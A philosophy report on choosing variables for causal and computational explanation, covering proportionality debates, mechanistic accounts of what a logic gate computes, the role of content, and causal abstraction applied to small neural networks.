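Even when the effect is fixed, proportionality may not select the grouping that people expect. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the condition looks effective only because its defenders consider a short list of variables. Woodward requires only that a variable be able to take at least two values, so a variable might have just the values "scarlet" and "cyan", a shade of greenish blue. The pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. Each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, as with "red or not red", so proportionality gives no reason to prefer either variable.

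The construction works for any event. One value is the exact condition that preceded the event, in as much detail as we like, and the other is any exact condition that would have led to a different outcome. For the 2.5-volt relay, a variable with the values "exactly 3 volts" and "exactly 1 volt" is as proportional as one that splits the whole range at 2.5. If the first variable is legitimate, we can't even use proportionality to justify grouping 3 volts with 4.

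A defender could add that the values of the cause should cover all the ways the effect might come about or fail to come about. Franklin-Hall calls this requirement exhaustivity and thinks Woodward had it in mind. It favors "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan", because only with the first can we tell what the pigeon would have done with a purple target. But the pigeon would probably also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. A variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" should therefore be better still, because it covers more possibilities. By the same reasoning, an ecologist who explains a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes should instead cite "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake". No ecologist explains anything like this, and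 Franklin-Hall concludes from this that the account is wrong.

Franklin-Hall argues that balancing exhaustivity against stability does not guarantee a good explanation. The connection between red targets and pecking depends on there being light, and the connection between food and pecking may depend on the air carrying a smell. A variable that combines them depends on all these conditions, so its relationship with pecking breaks down more easily. But the conditions can be built into the variable, so that its first value becomes "a red target and light, or food and moving air", and so on through the whole list. The relationship between this new variable and pecking is proportional and exhaustive, and no change in background conditions can upset it, yet it explains hardly anything about why the pigeon pecked.

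Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some further limit on variables. They could require the values to correspond to natural properties, but Woodward wants to avoid metaphysical commitments. Also, if we identify natural properties by looking at which ones scientists use, the requirement comes close to restating scientists' choices without explaining them. The limit could also be practical. The philosopher John Campbell prefers variables that people can control, which would favour psychological explanations of behaviour because we can change what people do more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons.

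### Replies to the objection

One reply is that "scarlet or cyan" is not an acceptable variable. It fails the usual requirement that a variable's values be mutually exclusive and cover every case, because a green target has neither value. The modeller can repair the variable by changing "cyan" to "any other colour", which makes it inaccurate, or by adding a value for each shade, which makes it too detailed. Likewise, a variable for the voltage on a wire must have a value when the wire is at 4 volts.

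For a single quantity and a given effect, the requirements together determine a unique grouping, which is the coarsest one under which interventions are unambiguous. Let f(v, w) be the effect when the input is v and the other inputs are w. Two voltages v and v′ belong to the same state if f(v, w) = f(v′, w) for every w. For input 1 of gate a, with the output split at 2.5 volts, this rule separates low from middle because they give different outputs when input 2 is low, and it merges middle with high because they give the same output whatever input 2 is. With the output split at 5 volts, it merges low with middle and separates high. With the output sorted into "outer" and "middle", it keeps all three input ranges apart, which is why no grouping of the inputs into two states worked for that output.

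"Every case" is ambiguous in this reply. If it means every colour of target, then food and tickling lie outside the variable, and the modeller can give them variables of their own. If it means every way of making a pigeon peck, we are back to Franklin-Hall's long list. Franklin-Hall raises two difficulties for using separate variables. First, a network of causal claims that includes "scarlet or cyan" would do as well as one that includes "red or not red". Second, once complex networks are compared with simple claims, the most detailed one always comes out best, because it can be used to answer the most questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The first difficulty disappears if each variable has to cover its own quantity, since "scarlet or cyan" doesn't cover colour. The second remains for anyone who wants to show that coarse explanations are best, but a coarse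 causal claim can be true without being the best explanation. A larger problem with the reply is that its rule sorts the values of a quantity but doesn't determine which quantities to use, so the modeller must already have separated colour from food, or the voltage on the wire from a finger pressing on the relay's contact.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, argues that interventionists can reject the long list without a theory of natural properties. For interventionists, the purpose of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Someone told that the pigeon pecked because it saw red, or was tickled, or was fed doesn't know which of these to change. If they learn instead that it pecked because the target was red, they know to change the colour and which colours would have made a difference. "Scarlet or cyan" identifies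 the right factor but omits how the pigeon would respond to most other colours. Blanchard concludes that a moderately abstract explanation does best because it identifies the specific factor to change and fully describes how the outcome depends on it.

This seems a good answer to the long list, since it explains the list's flaw in the interventionist's own terms. But it doesn't help us choose between the two ways of splitting gate a's voltages. Both describe the same factor, the voltage on a wire, and each gives the complete pattern for one of the two relays.

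Woodward (2018) himself weakens the proportionality condition in *Explanatory Autonomy* to avoid problems with earlier versions. According to Blanchard, the new version favours variables that more fully show how the effect depends on its causes, and it no longer forbids idle distinctions in the cause. Woodward was responding to an example by the philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. The old condition implies that "Y was 6 because X was 3" is a worse explanation than "Y was 6 because X was 3 or 22", which is hard to believe. The new condition gives no deep reason to prefer "red or not red" to a complete list of shades, or the other way round. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced that the example justifies allowing idle distinctions.

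For the 2.5-volt relay, the new condition still counts against splitting the output at 5 volts, because that split doesn't show when the contact closes. But it no longer favours the split at 2.5 volts over recording the exact voltage. Woodward adds conditional irrelevance to explain why the coarser variable is still good enough. Once we know that the voltage is above 2.5, its exact value makes no further difference to the relay, so we may leave it out, though including it isn't a mistake.

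### Measuring the fit between cause and effect

Philosophers have also tried to quantify these notions. In *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023), Alexander Gebharter and Markus Eronen draw on a measure of causal specificity from Paul Griffiths and colleagues. The measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause C and its effect E, I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C), where H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect in bits and H(E | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows the value an intervention gives C. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous, which roughly means having an explanatory role that their lower-level details don't replace. They find specificity more informative on this question.

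The gate's output and the 2.5-volt relay show how the measure works and why it needs care. Calculating it requires specifying how often interventions set the cause to each of its values. One option is to treat the values of the chosen variable as equally likely and, when a value covers two ranges, to treat those two ranges as equally likely within it. Another is to treat the low, middle and high ranges as equally likely, whichever variable describes them.

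| Variable for the output voltage | Bits, values equally likely | Bits, ranges equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Split at 2.5 volts | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Split at 5 volts | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| All three ranges | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The split at 5 volts does badly under both assumptions, because setting the voltage to "not above 5" leaves it open whether the contact closes. The split at 2.5 volts beats the variable with three ranges in the first column only because making its two values equally likely meant using low voltages half the time instead of a third. This doesn't prove that the coarser variable is the better cause. Merging values can't add information about an effect if the interventions stay the same. In the second column, where the physical interventions are the same for every variable, the two are equal.

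## Can the mechanism, its function or its content decide?

Proportionality selects a grouping of gate a's voltages only after someone has chosen an effect to explain. Mechanists start instead from the parts of a system and what they do. If there is an objective way to tell which parts and activities belong to a mechanism, it might also determine which states the parts have.

### Which parts belong to a mechanism

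The philosopher Carl Craver proposed the best-known test, mutual manipulability, in 2007 for explanations in neuroscience. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) state the test and then criticise it in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism if changing that activity changes what the whole system does, and changing what the whole does changes that activity. If neither is possible, the part is irrelevant.

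In the adding device made of gates a and b, holding gate a's output low makes the device give the wrong answer for 1 and 1. Making the device add 1 and 1 instead of 0 and 0 changes gate a's output. Gate a therefore passes both halves of Craver's test and belongs to the mechanism. The paint on the casing fails both halves, so it isn't part of the mechanism. A faint hum that gets louder as the gate's output rises passes only one half, since muffling the hum doesn't change any sums. Craver wants his test to exclude side effects like this, but the conditions he states cover only parts that pass both halves or fail both.

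Craver also requires the manipulations to be interventions in Woodward's sense, and critics have shown that this causes a problem. The gates do the adding together, so nobody can change it without changing at least one gate. An intervention on the adding should affect the gates only through the adding. But whatever the engineer does to change the adding also changes the gates more directly, so it doesn't count as an intervention. Craver accepts both of the objection's assumptions, that the relation between a whole and its parts isn't causal and that the whole's behaviour isn't reducible to theirs.

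In 2021 Craver and colleagues revised the account to say that a component is causally between the conditions that start the phenomenon and those that end it, and that researchers find components by matching experiments on the parts with experiments on the whole. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the revision turns the relation between part and whole into ordinary causation, gives no way to show that something is not a component, and leaves "causally between" unclear. They defend a different theory, No De-Coupling, which they say keeps the relation non-causal and separates components from everything else.

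Whichever version is right, the experimenter has to identify candidate parts and their states before starting. Raising gate a's output from 4 volts to 6 changes the gate's activity only if the engineer assigns those voltages to different states. Whether the whole system's behaviour changes also depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Once adding is chosen as the behaviour to explain, the experimenter can use mutual manipulability to show that gate a matters to it and the paint doesn't, but not to justify that choice.

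### Piccinini's account of computation

A theory specific to computing mechanisms might do better. In 2007, Piccinini defined a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of output digits from strings of input digits by a general rule. The rule applies to all the relevant strings and may also depend on the mechanism's internal states. The definition does not require the digits to represent anything.

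In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes summarises the more general version that Piccinini had reached by 2020, in which a computing system is a medium-independent mechanism whose teleological function is to process "vehicles" according to a rule. Vehicles are the things the mechanism works on, such as the voltages in a circuit.

A mechanism is medium-independent if both it and its vehicles, the things it operates on, could be made of different materials. A mousetrap meets only half of this condition. People can build one from a spring, or from a laser that triggers a falling cage, but it always has to work on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another meets the whole condition. People can build it in many ways, and anything that can vary in enough distinguishable ways can carry the numbers. Piccinini's term for these ways a vehicle can vary is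 "degrees of freedom".

A teleological function is what something is for. On Piccinini's definition, it is a causal role that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. A heart pumps blood, makes a noise and produces electrical signals, but without medical help only the pumping contributes to survival. Teleological functions allow Piccinini to say that a computation has gone wrong. A mechanism miscomputes if its output for a certain input differs from the output given by the function it is computing.

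Whether a gate has miscomputed can depend on how its voltages are grouped. For example, a worn gate might put out 6 volts when one input is low and the other is high, where it used to put out a voltage in the middle range.

| | Split at 2.5 volts | Split at 5 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Correct output | 1 (OR) | 0 (AND) |
| Output of the worn gate | 1 | 1 |
| Has it miscomputed? | no | yes |

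So the engineer can't find the right grouping by looking for errors, because the grouping determines what counts as an error. The engineer must already know what the gate is supposed to do.

Piccinini's account does rule out arbitrary groupings. Putnam and Searle argued that almost everything computes everything. In Piccinini's reconstruction of their argument, physical quantities such as voltage can take uncountably many values, while an ordinary computational description has only countably many states. If any grouping of the physical states is allowed, someone can therefore match the history of almost any object to any computation. Piccinini concludes that not every grouping is allowed, since engineers and neuroscientists use evidence to settle which computation a system performs. This is a good reply to Putnam and Searle, but it doesn't decide between gate a's two groupings, because both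 fit the evidence about the gate.

Other critics think that computation is too abstract for a mechanistic explanation. According to Fuentes, Sabrina Haimovici posed a dilemma for mechanists. If they leave out the physical details, they have only a sketch of a mechanism, and if they include them, the explanation no longer applies to computers made of other materials. Fuentes answers that abstract mechanisms have their own components, such as logic gates, whose causal properties many physical systems share. Two such mechanisms are of the same type if they have the same basic components, organised in the same way. He adds that experiments like Craver's aren't enough to identify these components, because each is done on a particular device and doesn't show which of the device's properties to leave out. The proposal explains how a circuit of transistors and a circuit of water pipes can both add.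 However, someone who lists gate a among the components must first decide whether to list it as an AND gate or an OR gate.

### Answers from inside the device

Some mechanists hold that what a device computes depends only on the device itself. Dewhurst individuates computing devices by their physical structure, and he concludes that the three-level device has three types of digit and two processors. In his view, the nine-row table fully describes its computation. People who describe the device with two digits have chosen how to group the three, and Dewhurst regards this choice as irrelevant to what the device computes.

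Imagine a second adding device whose gates distinguish only voltages below 5 from voltages above 5. People could use either device to add, but Dewhurst accepts the surprising consequence that the two perform different computations, because the first has three types of digit and the second has two. He says that they share an algorithm, and that treating this as computational equivalence would miss an interesting difference.

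Another drawback, which Dewhurst admitted, is that the view may imply that no two devices ever perform the same computation. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, points out that this would apply even to two AND gates in the same phone, built to the same design by the same manufacturer.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this by individuating computations by function instead of physical structure. As Fresco describes the proposal, two inputs belong to the same "equivalence class" if the whole device responds to them uniformly, and each equivalence class is a digit. A gate with ranges of 1–3 and 4–6 volts is then equivalent to one with ranges of 2–4 and 5–7 volts, and also to a hydraulic gate that responds to two ranges of water flow. The gates share a pattern that takes two classes of input to two classes of output. Coelho Mollo leaves it to logic to determine whether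 that pattern is AND or OR. On his account, the three-level device has three digits because its outputs distinguish all three ranges.

Fresco's main worry is that a researcher can't identify the classes without already assuming which function the device computes. To know which inputs the device treats uniformly, the researcher has to know what behaviour to explain. If that behaviour is producing a certain output only when both inputs are above a threshold, the researcher has already described the device as computing AND.

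Gate a shows that the worry is serious. What counts as treating two inputs "uniformly" depends on how we group the gate's outputs, and gate a meets the condition whether we use three classes, a split at 2.5 volts or a split at 5 volts. Coelho Mollo can prefer three classes because they capture more about how the gate behaves than either split does, but a finer division might capture even more.

Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, want to keep Dewhurst's approach without its drawback. On their account, two systems perform the same computation if they have the same number of digit types, the same number of processing units and the same relation between inputs and outputs. An electrical gate and a hydraulic gate can meet these conditions even though their parts aren't interchangeable. The IBM 709 and the IBM 7090, for example, had the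 same circuit logic diagrams, but the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors.

On this test a three-level adding device differs from a two-level one, as Dewhurst said, even though both compute the same mathematical function. Fresco and Miłkowski also accept that a gate may still be interpretable as either AND or OR. But when they compare two gates with slightly different voltage ranges, they say that the gates' equivalence depends partly on whether the larger system is sensitive to the difference. If so, we can't count a gate's digits by looking at the gate alone. For example, if the larger system responded only to voltages above 5, we would have a reason to count two digits in gate a rather than three.

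These accounts give a reasonable answer to the question of what gate a can do. They don't help explain why a relay closed or why the device displayed the right sum, because the three ranges include a distinction that makes no difference to either outcome.

### Answers from the surroundings

Piccinini thinks a device's computation depends partly on its surroundings, but only on the nearest ones. *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* quotes his view that what matters is how the device interacts with its transducers, which convert signals on the way in and out. A computer's transducers include its keyboard and screen, and a nervous system's are the sense receptors and muscle fibres. Piccinini compares this with photosynthesis, where plants absorb many kinds of radiation and we find out which kinds matter by seeing which have important effects.

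Harbecke and Shagrir take a three-level gate with gate a's table and connect it to a robot arm, which moves in proportion to the gate's output voltage. The arm's movements can be grouped in several ways.

| Output of the gate | Angle of the arm | Only large movements count | Medium and large movements count | Three kinds of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | below 45° | no movement | no movement | no movement |
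| middle | 45° to 90° | no movement | movement | little movement |
| high | above 90° | movement | movement | great movement |
| Function computed | | AND | OR | three-valued |

The arm moves in the same way in every column, so its movements don't determine which column is right. Connecting the arm replaces the question of how to group voltages with the question of how to group angles. This happens because the arm responds smoothly. If the output went to a relay that closed at 5 volts, the gate's immediate surroundings would provide a sharp distinction, and Piccinini could say that the gate computes AND. On his account, then, what the three-level gate computes depends on what it is connected to, and some connections don't determine an answer.

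Harbecke and Shagrir also consider their aircraft marshaller, who raises one arm for each beep in his earphones, working in two places. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when he raises both arms. They ignore a single raised arm because he may just be stretching. On an aircraft carrier, one raised arm means that a wheel isn't properly out, and the helicopter pilot takes off again. The pilot does the same if both arms go up. The marshaller hears the same beeps and makes the same movements in both places, but Harbecke and Shagrir say he computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier.

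They conclude that a system's context helps to determine what it computes, and that the relevant context can lie beyond its inputs and outputs. The example supports this if we want a single answer about what the marshaller computes. But a difference-making account would also predict that context matters here. The pilots work like the two relays in the previous section. One kind responds to any raised arm and the other only to two raised arms, so each gives us a different effect to explain. The context helps because it includes the pilots, whose responses already sort the marshaller's movements.

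A further example, from Harbecke and Shagrir, is less convincing. They imagine moving a retina into a device that uses it only to carry heat. The retina receives the same light and sends out the same signals as before, but they say it no longer computes anything. Someone who thinks that computation depends on internal structure can reply that the retina still computes and the new device doesn't use the result.

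### Functions that reach into the world

Fresco argues that which computation a system performs can depend on the system's wider function, and that objects in the world can themselves be inputs and outputs of the computation. He calls this "long-arm" individuation. When nearby facts are enough to determine the computation, he sees no need to look further.

He imagines two rodents with roughly the same brain circuit. One input is the hormone orexin, which signals hunger, and the other comes from the visual system and signals that food is in sight. The output is a command to look for food. A hopping mouse probably gains more energy than it uses only if it searches when it is hungry and can see food, so its circuit has the function of computing AND. A golden hamster stores food in its cheeks, so it benefits from searching when either input is positive, and its circuit computes OR.

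Fresco then turns to the three-level gate and imagines a howler monkey whose behavior follows a similar table. One input depends on how hungry the monkey is, the other on how much food is in the tree. The monkey stays where it is if it isn't hungry and the tree has little food. It climbs high if it is very hungry and the tree has plenty of food, and otherwise it climbs to a medium height. Both kinds of climbing are movement, so Fresco concludes that the system computes OR.

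He calls this only a partial reply to Shagrir, because the table doesn't quite suit a monkey. Ripe fruit grows mostly at the top of the tree, but in the table the monkey climbs only halfway when it isn't hungry and there is a lot of fruit. The verdict also depends on what is being explained. It fits an explanation of why the monkey climbs instead of staying put, but someone who wanted to explain why the monkey reaches the top would group the medium climb with not climbing, and would get AND. Both behaviours could contribute to survival, so the monkey's needs don't obviously favour either explanation.

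Fresco considers the objection that he has built the answer into the function. He admits that he designed his examples to show how natural selection could favour one computation over another, but says that the selection pressures in them are biologically plausible. That seems fair, because if an ancestor's circuit was selected for triggering a search only when both inputs were positive, this is a historical fact whether or not anyone finds it useful.

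The answer then depends on which theory of function is right. Suppose a surgeon swaps the mouse's and hamster's circuits. If a circuit's function comes only from the evolution of its species, the hamster may now have a circuit for computing AND, but if functions can also come from learning during an animal's life, the circuit may acquire a new one. Fresco prefers to leave the result open and says experiments could in principle settle what the circuits end up doing. He also mentions theories that base functions on design, which would cover calculators as well as animals.

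A theory based on design settles the function of an engineered gate a whenever the designer had a clear purpose. Gate a is an AND gate if the designer wanted an adding device, and an OR gate if the designer wanted an alarm that goes off when either sensor responds. If the designer connected both relays on purpose, the gate has both functions. The theory does not help with a gate that someone found in a drawer, and it may not help with a trained neural network, because training rewards the final output and leaves the internal states unspecified.

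### Context without the connecting mechanism

Harbecke and Shagrir deny that a full explanation should describe how the system is connected to its context, even if context matters. In another version of their example, the marshaller is in the control tower, where colleagues whisper "beep" in his ears and he presses buttons to raise the arms of a robot on the runway. The chain of causes between him and the pilots has changed completely, but he seems to be performing the same computation as before.

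Their scientific example is David Marr and Ellen Hildreth's 1980 theory of edge detection. According to the theory, early vision smooths the image on the retina, calculates how quickly the change in brightness is itself changing, and locates edges where this quantity passes through zero.

Suppose the brightness along a row of points is 10, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 50. The changes from each point to the next are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0. The changes in those changes are 10, 10, −10 and −10. The sign switches from positive to negative in the middle of the row, where the brightness rises most steeply. Locating this switch helps to find objects because, in our world, sharp changes in brightness usually occur at the boundaries of surfaces or of light and shadow. Marr and Hildreth use this fact about the environment to explain why the visual system computes what it does, without describing how light travels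 from the object to the eye.

Harbecke and Shagrir think the explanation works because the visual system and the scene have a similar mathematical structure. They would expect the same explanation to hold if a camera sent a picture of a butterfly to a tablet in front of the eye. They conclude that computational explanations can have non-mechanistic parts, which is a problem for anyone who thinks describing the mechanism is always enough.

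They are right that the explanation can leave out the connecting mechanism, but causal explanations leave things out all the time. The model of the lamp circuit had no variable for the battery, although the lamp wouldn't light without one. Marr and Hildreth can likewise treat the link between scene and retina as a background condition. If fog scattered the light so that edges in the scene no longer produced sharp changes on the retina, their explanation would fail. The link therefore has to be reliable, even if nobody describes it.

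### Content as the deciding factor

Shagrir goes further and says that content, or what the states represent, decides between the groupings. He argues from simultaneous implementation, in which a system such as the three-level device implements several logical structures at once and its physical makeup doesn't favour any of them. But a theory of what a system computes usually picks out one structure, based on the task the system performs. Cognitive scientists describe tasks by their content, such as working out the depth of objects from two images. Shagrir concludes that content helps determine which computation a system performs, although implementing a structure doesn't itself require content.

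If the states of the three-level device represent numbers and its task is to add them, the voltages should be split at 5 volts, and gate a computes AND. If the gate's output drives the robot arm and every output above 2.5 volts represents movement, the gate computes OR.

Sprevak reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Fresco, he argues that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one have such different inputs and outputs that they share no physical or functional properties, so their equivalence must lie in what they represent. But the gates do share an abstract property of the kind described by Coelho Mollo and by Fresco and Miłkowski. Both gates sort their inputs into two classes, and only one combination of inputs produces the less frequent output. They share this pattern even if nobody has given the classes a meaning.

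The argument from tasks is harder to dismiss, but it also has gaps. Fresco reports two replies from mechanists. The first is that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as learning or seeing depth, and use task performance only as evidence. The second, from Piccinini, is that an explanation need not classify things in the same way as what it explains. For example, a theory can explain how someone recognises a face without classifying the states of their neurons by what those states represent.

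Functions may also settle the grouping as content would, without being content. Hearts have functions but don't represent anything. On some theories, a state represents an object only if the animal can track the object through several different cues, or can perceive it as the same when the light or the distance changes. Fresco's rodents could have a circuit whose function is to compute AND but whose states don't meet these conditions. The three-level device shows that something beyond the device has to settle the grouping, but it doesn't show that content has to.

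The philosopher Frances Egan gives content an even smaller role. On her view, the core of the explanation in a computational theory of vision is that a mechanism computes a certain mathematical function. She calls talk of edges and surfaces a "gloss", which shows how computing that function helps an animal in its normal surroundings. If the same mechanism were part of a system for hearing, it would still compute the same function, but nobody would say it was finding the edges of objects.

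Egan and Shagrir agree that environmental content helps us understand why a computation is useful, but they disagree over whether the computation is fixed independently of this content. The three-level device is awkward for Egan because it computes OR under one grouping and AND under another, and these are different mathematical functions. She could appeal to the device's biological or engineering function to select one of them, or accept that it computes both. Both answers would let her keep treating content as a gloss, but neither follows from the mathematics alone.

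### Whether content can make a difference

If content helps to determine a system's computational states, we would expect it to affect what the system does. Many philosophers have suspected that it doesn't, because a circuit responds to the voltage on its wires and not to what the voltage means. Michael Rescorla used an interventionist account of causal relevance in 2014 to argue that content can be causally relevant to computation. He rejected the popular picture of computation as the manipulation of meaningless symbols.

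Whether the content of gate a's input makes a difference to its output depends on which variables we compare. Suppose an operator has used high voltages to stand for 1 and decides that they will now stand for 0. The content of the input changes, but every voltage stays the same. So content makes no difference to the output voltage when the physical input stays fixed.

But the operator might change the number that the input represents from 0 to 1 in the usual way, by raising the voltage. If both the content and the effect are numbers, the operator intervenes on one number and thereby changes another. For example, if input 2 represents 1, changing input 1 from 0 to 1 changes the sum from 1 to 2. An engineer who wants a different sum has to know which numbers the input voltages represent, as well as the voltages themselves.

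Woodward's requirement of independent fixability explains why it is hard to test the possible objection that the voltage is the only real cause in this case. As long as the code stays the same, setting the voltage also sets the number, so the two variables can't go into one model as separate causes. A model with only the numbers can still be correct about what would happen if someone changed an input. This is enough for content to make a difference on an interventionist account, though it is a weaker result than showing that meaning physically moves electrons.

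### Does content presuppose the states?

Using content to select the variables faces a more serious problem. On many theories, what a state represents depends on its causes and effects. A state might represent rain because rain normally causes it, or because it makes the animal look for shelter. To examine a state's causes and effects, we must already have decided which physical conditions count as that state. Dewhurst describes the threat as a "vicious" circle, in which computational structure determines content while content determines computational structure.

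Suppose each input of gate a comes from a light sensor that produces a low voltage in darkness, a middle voltage at dusk and a high voltage in daylight. If we split the voltages at 2.5 volts, an input of 1 occurs when there is at least some light, so on a causal theory it would represent some light. If we split them at 5 volts, an input of 1 occurs only in daylight, so on the same theory it would represent daylight. We can't use the content to choose between the groupings, because the content depends on which grouping we have already chosen.

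The circle isn't always vicious. People who use a calculator can decide what its states represent, and its circuits don't have to determine this first. A scientist can also know from an animal's behaviour that it distinguishes day from night, and then look for internal states that fit. Here, though, the behaviour breaks the circle, and Shagrir's insistence that the visual system's task doesn't depend on the observer would have to rest on facts of this kind.

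A supporter of content might also suggest settling the grouping and the content together, by looking for a pair that fit. This is reasonable, and it would exclude the grouping that merges darkness with daylight, since the gate responds to those two differently. But it wouldn't decide between the splits at 2.5 and 5 volts, because "some light" fits the first and "daylight" fits the second. Shagrir's appeal to a shared mathematical structure has the same limitation, because we can compare a system's structure with its environment's only after identifying the states of both.

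The difficulty remains even with more exact criteria for representation. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for deciding whether part of a language-processing network represents a property, and Geiger, Harding and Icard apply them to causal explanations of networks. The part must carry information about the property, and the system must use this information to perform its task. Misrepresentation must also be possible, so that putting the part into the wrong state makes the system behave as if the property were different.

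In the light sensor example, both groupings can meet the criteria. Suppose the gate's output goes to the two relays from the previous section. An input of 1 carries information about some light under one grouping and about daylight under the other, and in each case one of the relays depends on it. If someone applies 6 volts to an input in the dark, both relays can respond as they would in daylight. The criteria exclude states that nothing uses, but they don't determine which use matters.

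The four-input circuit from the beginning of the report shows that the criteria can also depend on the other variables in the model. B1 carries information about whether the first two inputs are equal, and the circuit's output depends on it. Setting B1 to 0 while those inputs are equal makes the circuit give the output it would give if they were different. B1 therefore meets all three criteria.

D1, its counterpart in the other model of the circuit, carries the same information. But D1 isn't a cause of the output in that model, so it fails the criterion of use, and setting it wrongly doesn't make the circuit behave as if the inputs were different. The same physical condition therefore represents equality in one model and not in the other. A researcher who applies the criteria to a neural network must first choose which quantities calculated from its activations will serve as B1 and B2.

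## How does causal abstraction match variables to a system?

A researcher looking for B1 and B2 in a neural network can combine its many activations (the numbers its units hold while it processes an input) in countless ways. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a combination can stand for B1 only if changing it affects the network in the way that changing B1 affects the simple model.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks to the weather and the economy, whose many small variables researchers want to summarise with a few large ones. Chalupka and colleagues analysed weather patterns this way in 2016. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues defined when two causal models can both accurately describe one system. Beckers and Halpern added in 2019 that each large variable might summarise its own group of small ones. Neural networks suit the theory better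 than the weather because researchers can measure and reset every small variable in a network exactly.

### Running a model and translating its state

Call the detailed model L and the simpler one H. An exact transformation of L into H uses two maps. The map τ (tau) takes a complete state of L, with a value for every variable, and returns a complete state of H. The map ω (omega) takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L under these maps if

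τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. L_i is the model L after the intervention, and Run(L_i) is its solution. The left side describes an engineer who intervenes on the detailed system, waits for it to settle and then translates the result. The right side describes an engineer who translates the intervention first and then works out what the simple model does. They must always arrive at the same state of H.

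Gate a, from the three-level device, can serve as L, with its exact voltages as variables. Suppose τ turns every voltage above 5 into a 1 and every other voltage into a 0. If the inputs are 7 volts and 4 volts, gate a puts out a voltage in the middle range, which τ turns into 0. An AND gate with the corresponding inputs, 1 and 0, also puts out 0. The two gates agree for every other pair of input voltages too, so an AND gate is an exact transformation of gate a. An OR gate is also an exact transformation of gate a if τ splits the voltages at 2.5 instead.

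Merging low voltages with high ones fails, as it did under Woodward's requirement of unambiguous effects. Two interventions on the gate can translate into the same intervention on H but have different results, and no simple gate can match both. So only the same two groupings satisfy the equation.

The result also depends on which interventions ω covers. If ω covered only interventions that put both inputs in the same range, even merging low with high would pass, because two low inputs give a low output, two middle inputs a middle one, and two high inputs a high one. Anyone who claims that H is an exact transformation of L must therefore specify which interventions the claim covers.

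### Grouping variables and merging values

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation built from non-overlapping sets of low-level variables, with one set, Π_X, for each variable X of the simple model. A function π_X maps the values of the variables in Π_X to a value of X. Any low-level variables that belong to no set are left out of the simple model. These choices determine τ, which translates a state by applying each π_X to its set, and ω, which translates an intervention on all of Π_X into an intervention on X.

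Geiger and colleagues show that every such matching consists of three operations, which correspond to decisions any modeller makes. The modeller leaves some variables out, combines others into one, and treats several values of a variable as the same. They connect merging values with proportionality and Yablo's pigeon example.

Merging values is the easiest step to get wrong, as one of their examples shows. A small model computes the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2, using the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

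- Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- Z = ½(Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

For the inputs 5 and 3, the three intermediate values are 2, 0 and 8, and Z is 5. A modeller can leave out Y3 and let Z depend directly on x1 and x2. They can then combine Y1 and Y2 into a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers. Geiger and colleagues finally merge these pairs into two values, 1 if x1 is at least as large as x2 and 0 otherwise. In the resulting model, Z equals x1 if the merged variable is 1 and x2 if it is 0.

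This model gives the right maximum for every input, but it isn't an abstraction of the original by their definition. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and someone sets the pair (Y1, Y2) to (3, 0), as if x1 were larger by 3. The detailed model then outputs half of 3 + 0 + 1 + 2, which is 3. In the simple model, the same intervention sets the merged variable to 1, so Z equals x1, which is 1. The detailed model's output depends on how far apart the numbers are, which the merged variable doesn't record. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input but different outputs under the same intervention.

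### A network that compares two pairs

In the "hierarchical equality" task, someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought, and both humans and chimpanzees can succeed at it. The four-input circuit from the beginning of the report solves this task. B1 represents whether the first pair matches, B2 represents whether the second pair matches, and the output C represents whether B1 and B2 are equal.

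Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a small neural network that also solves the task. It has four binary inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit.

| First row | Second row |
|---|---|
| U1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | W1 = ReLU(U1 + U2 − U3 − U4) |
| U2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) | W2 = ReLU(U3 + U4 − U1 − U2) |
| U3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) | W3 = ReLU(U1 + U2) |
| U4 = ReLU(x4 − x3) | W4 = ReLU(U3 + U4) |

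The output is Y = ReLU(W1 + W2 − 0.99·W3 − 0.99·W4). The network's answer is "alike" if Y is 0 and "not alike" if Y is positive.

| | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) | Input (1, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| U1 to U4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| W1 to W4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | −1.98 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0 | 0.01 |
| Answer | alike | not alike |

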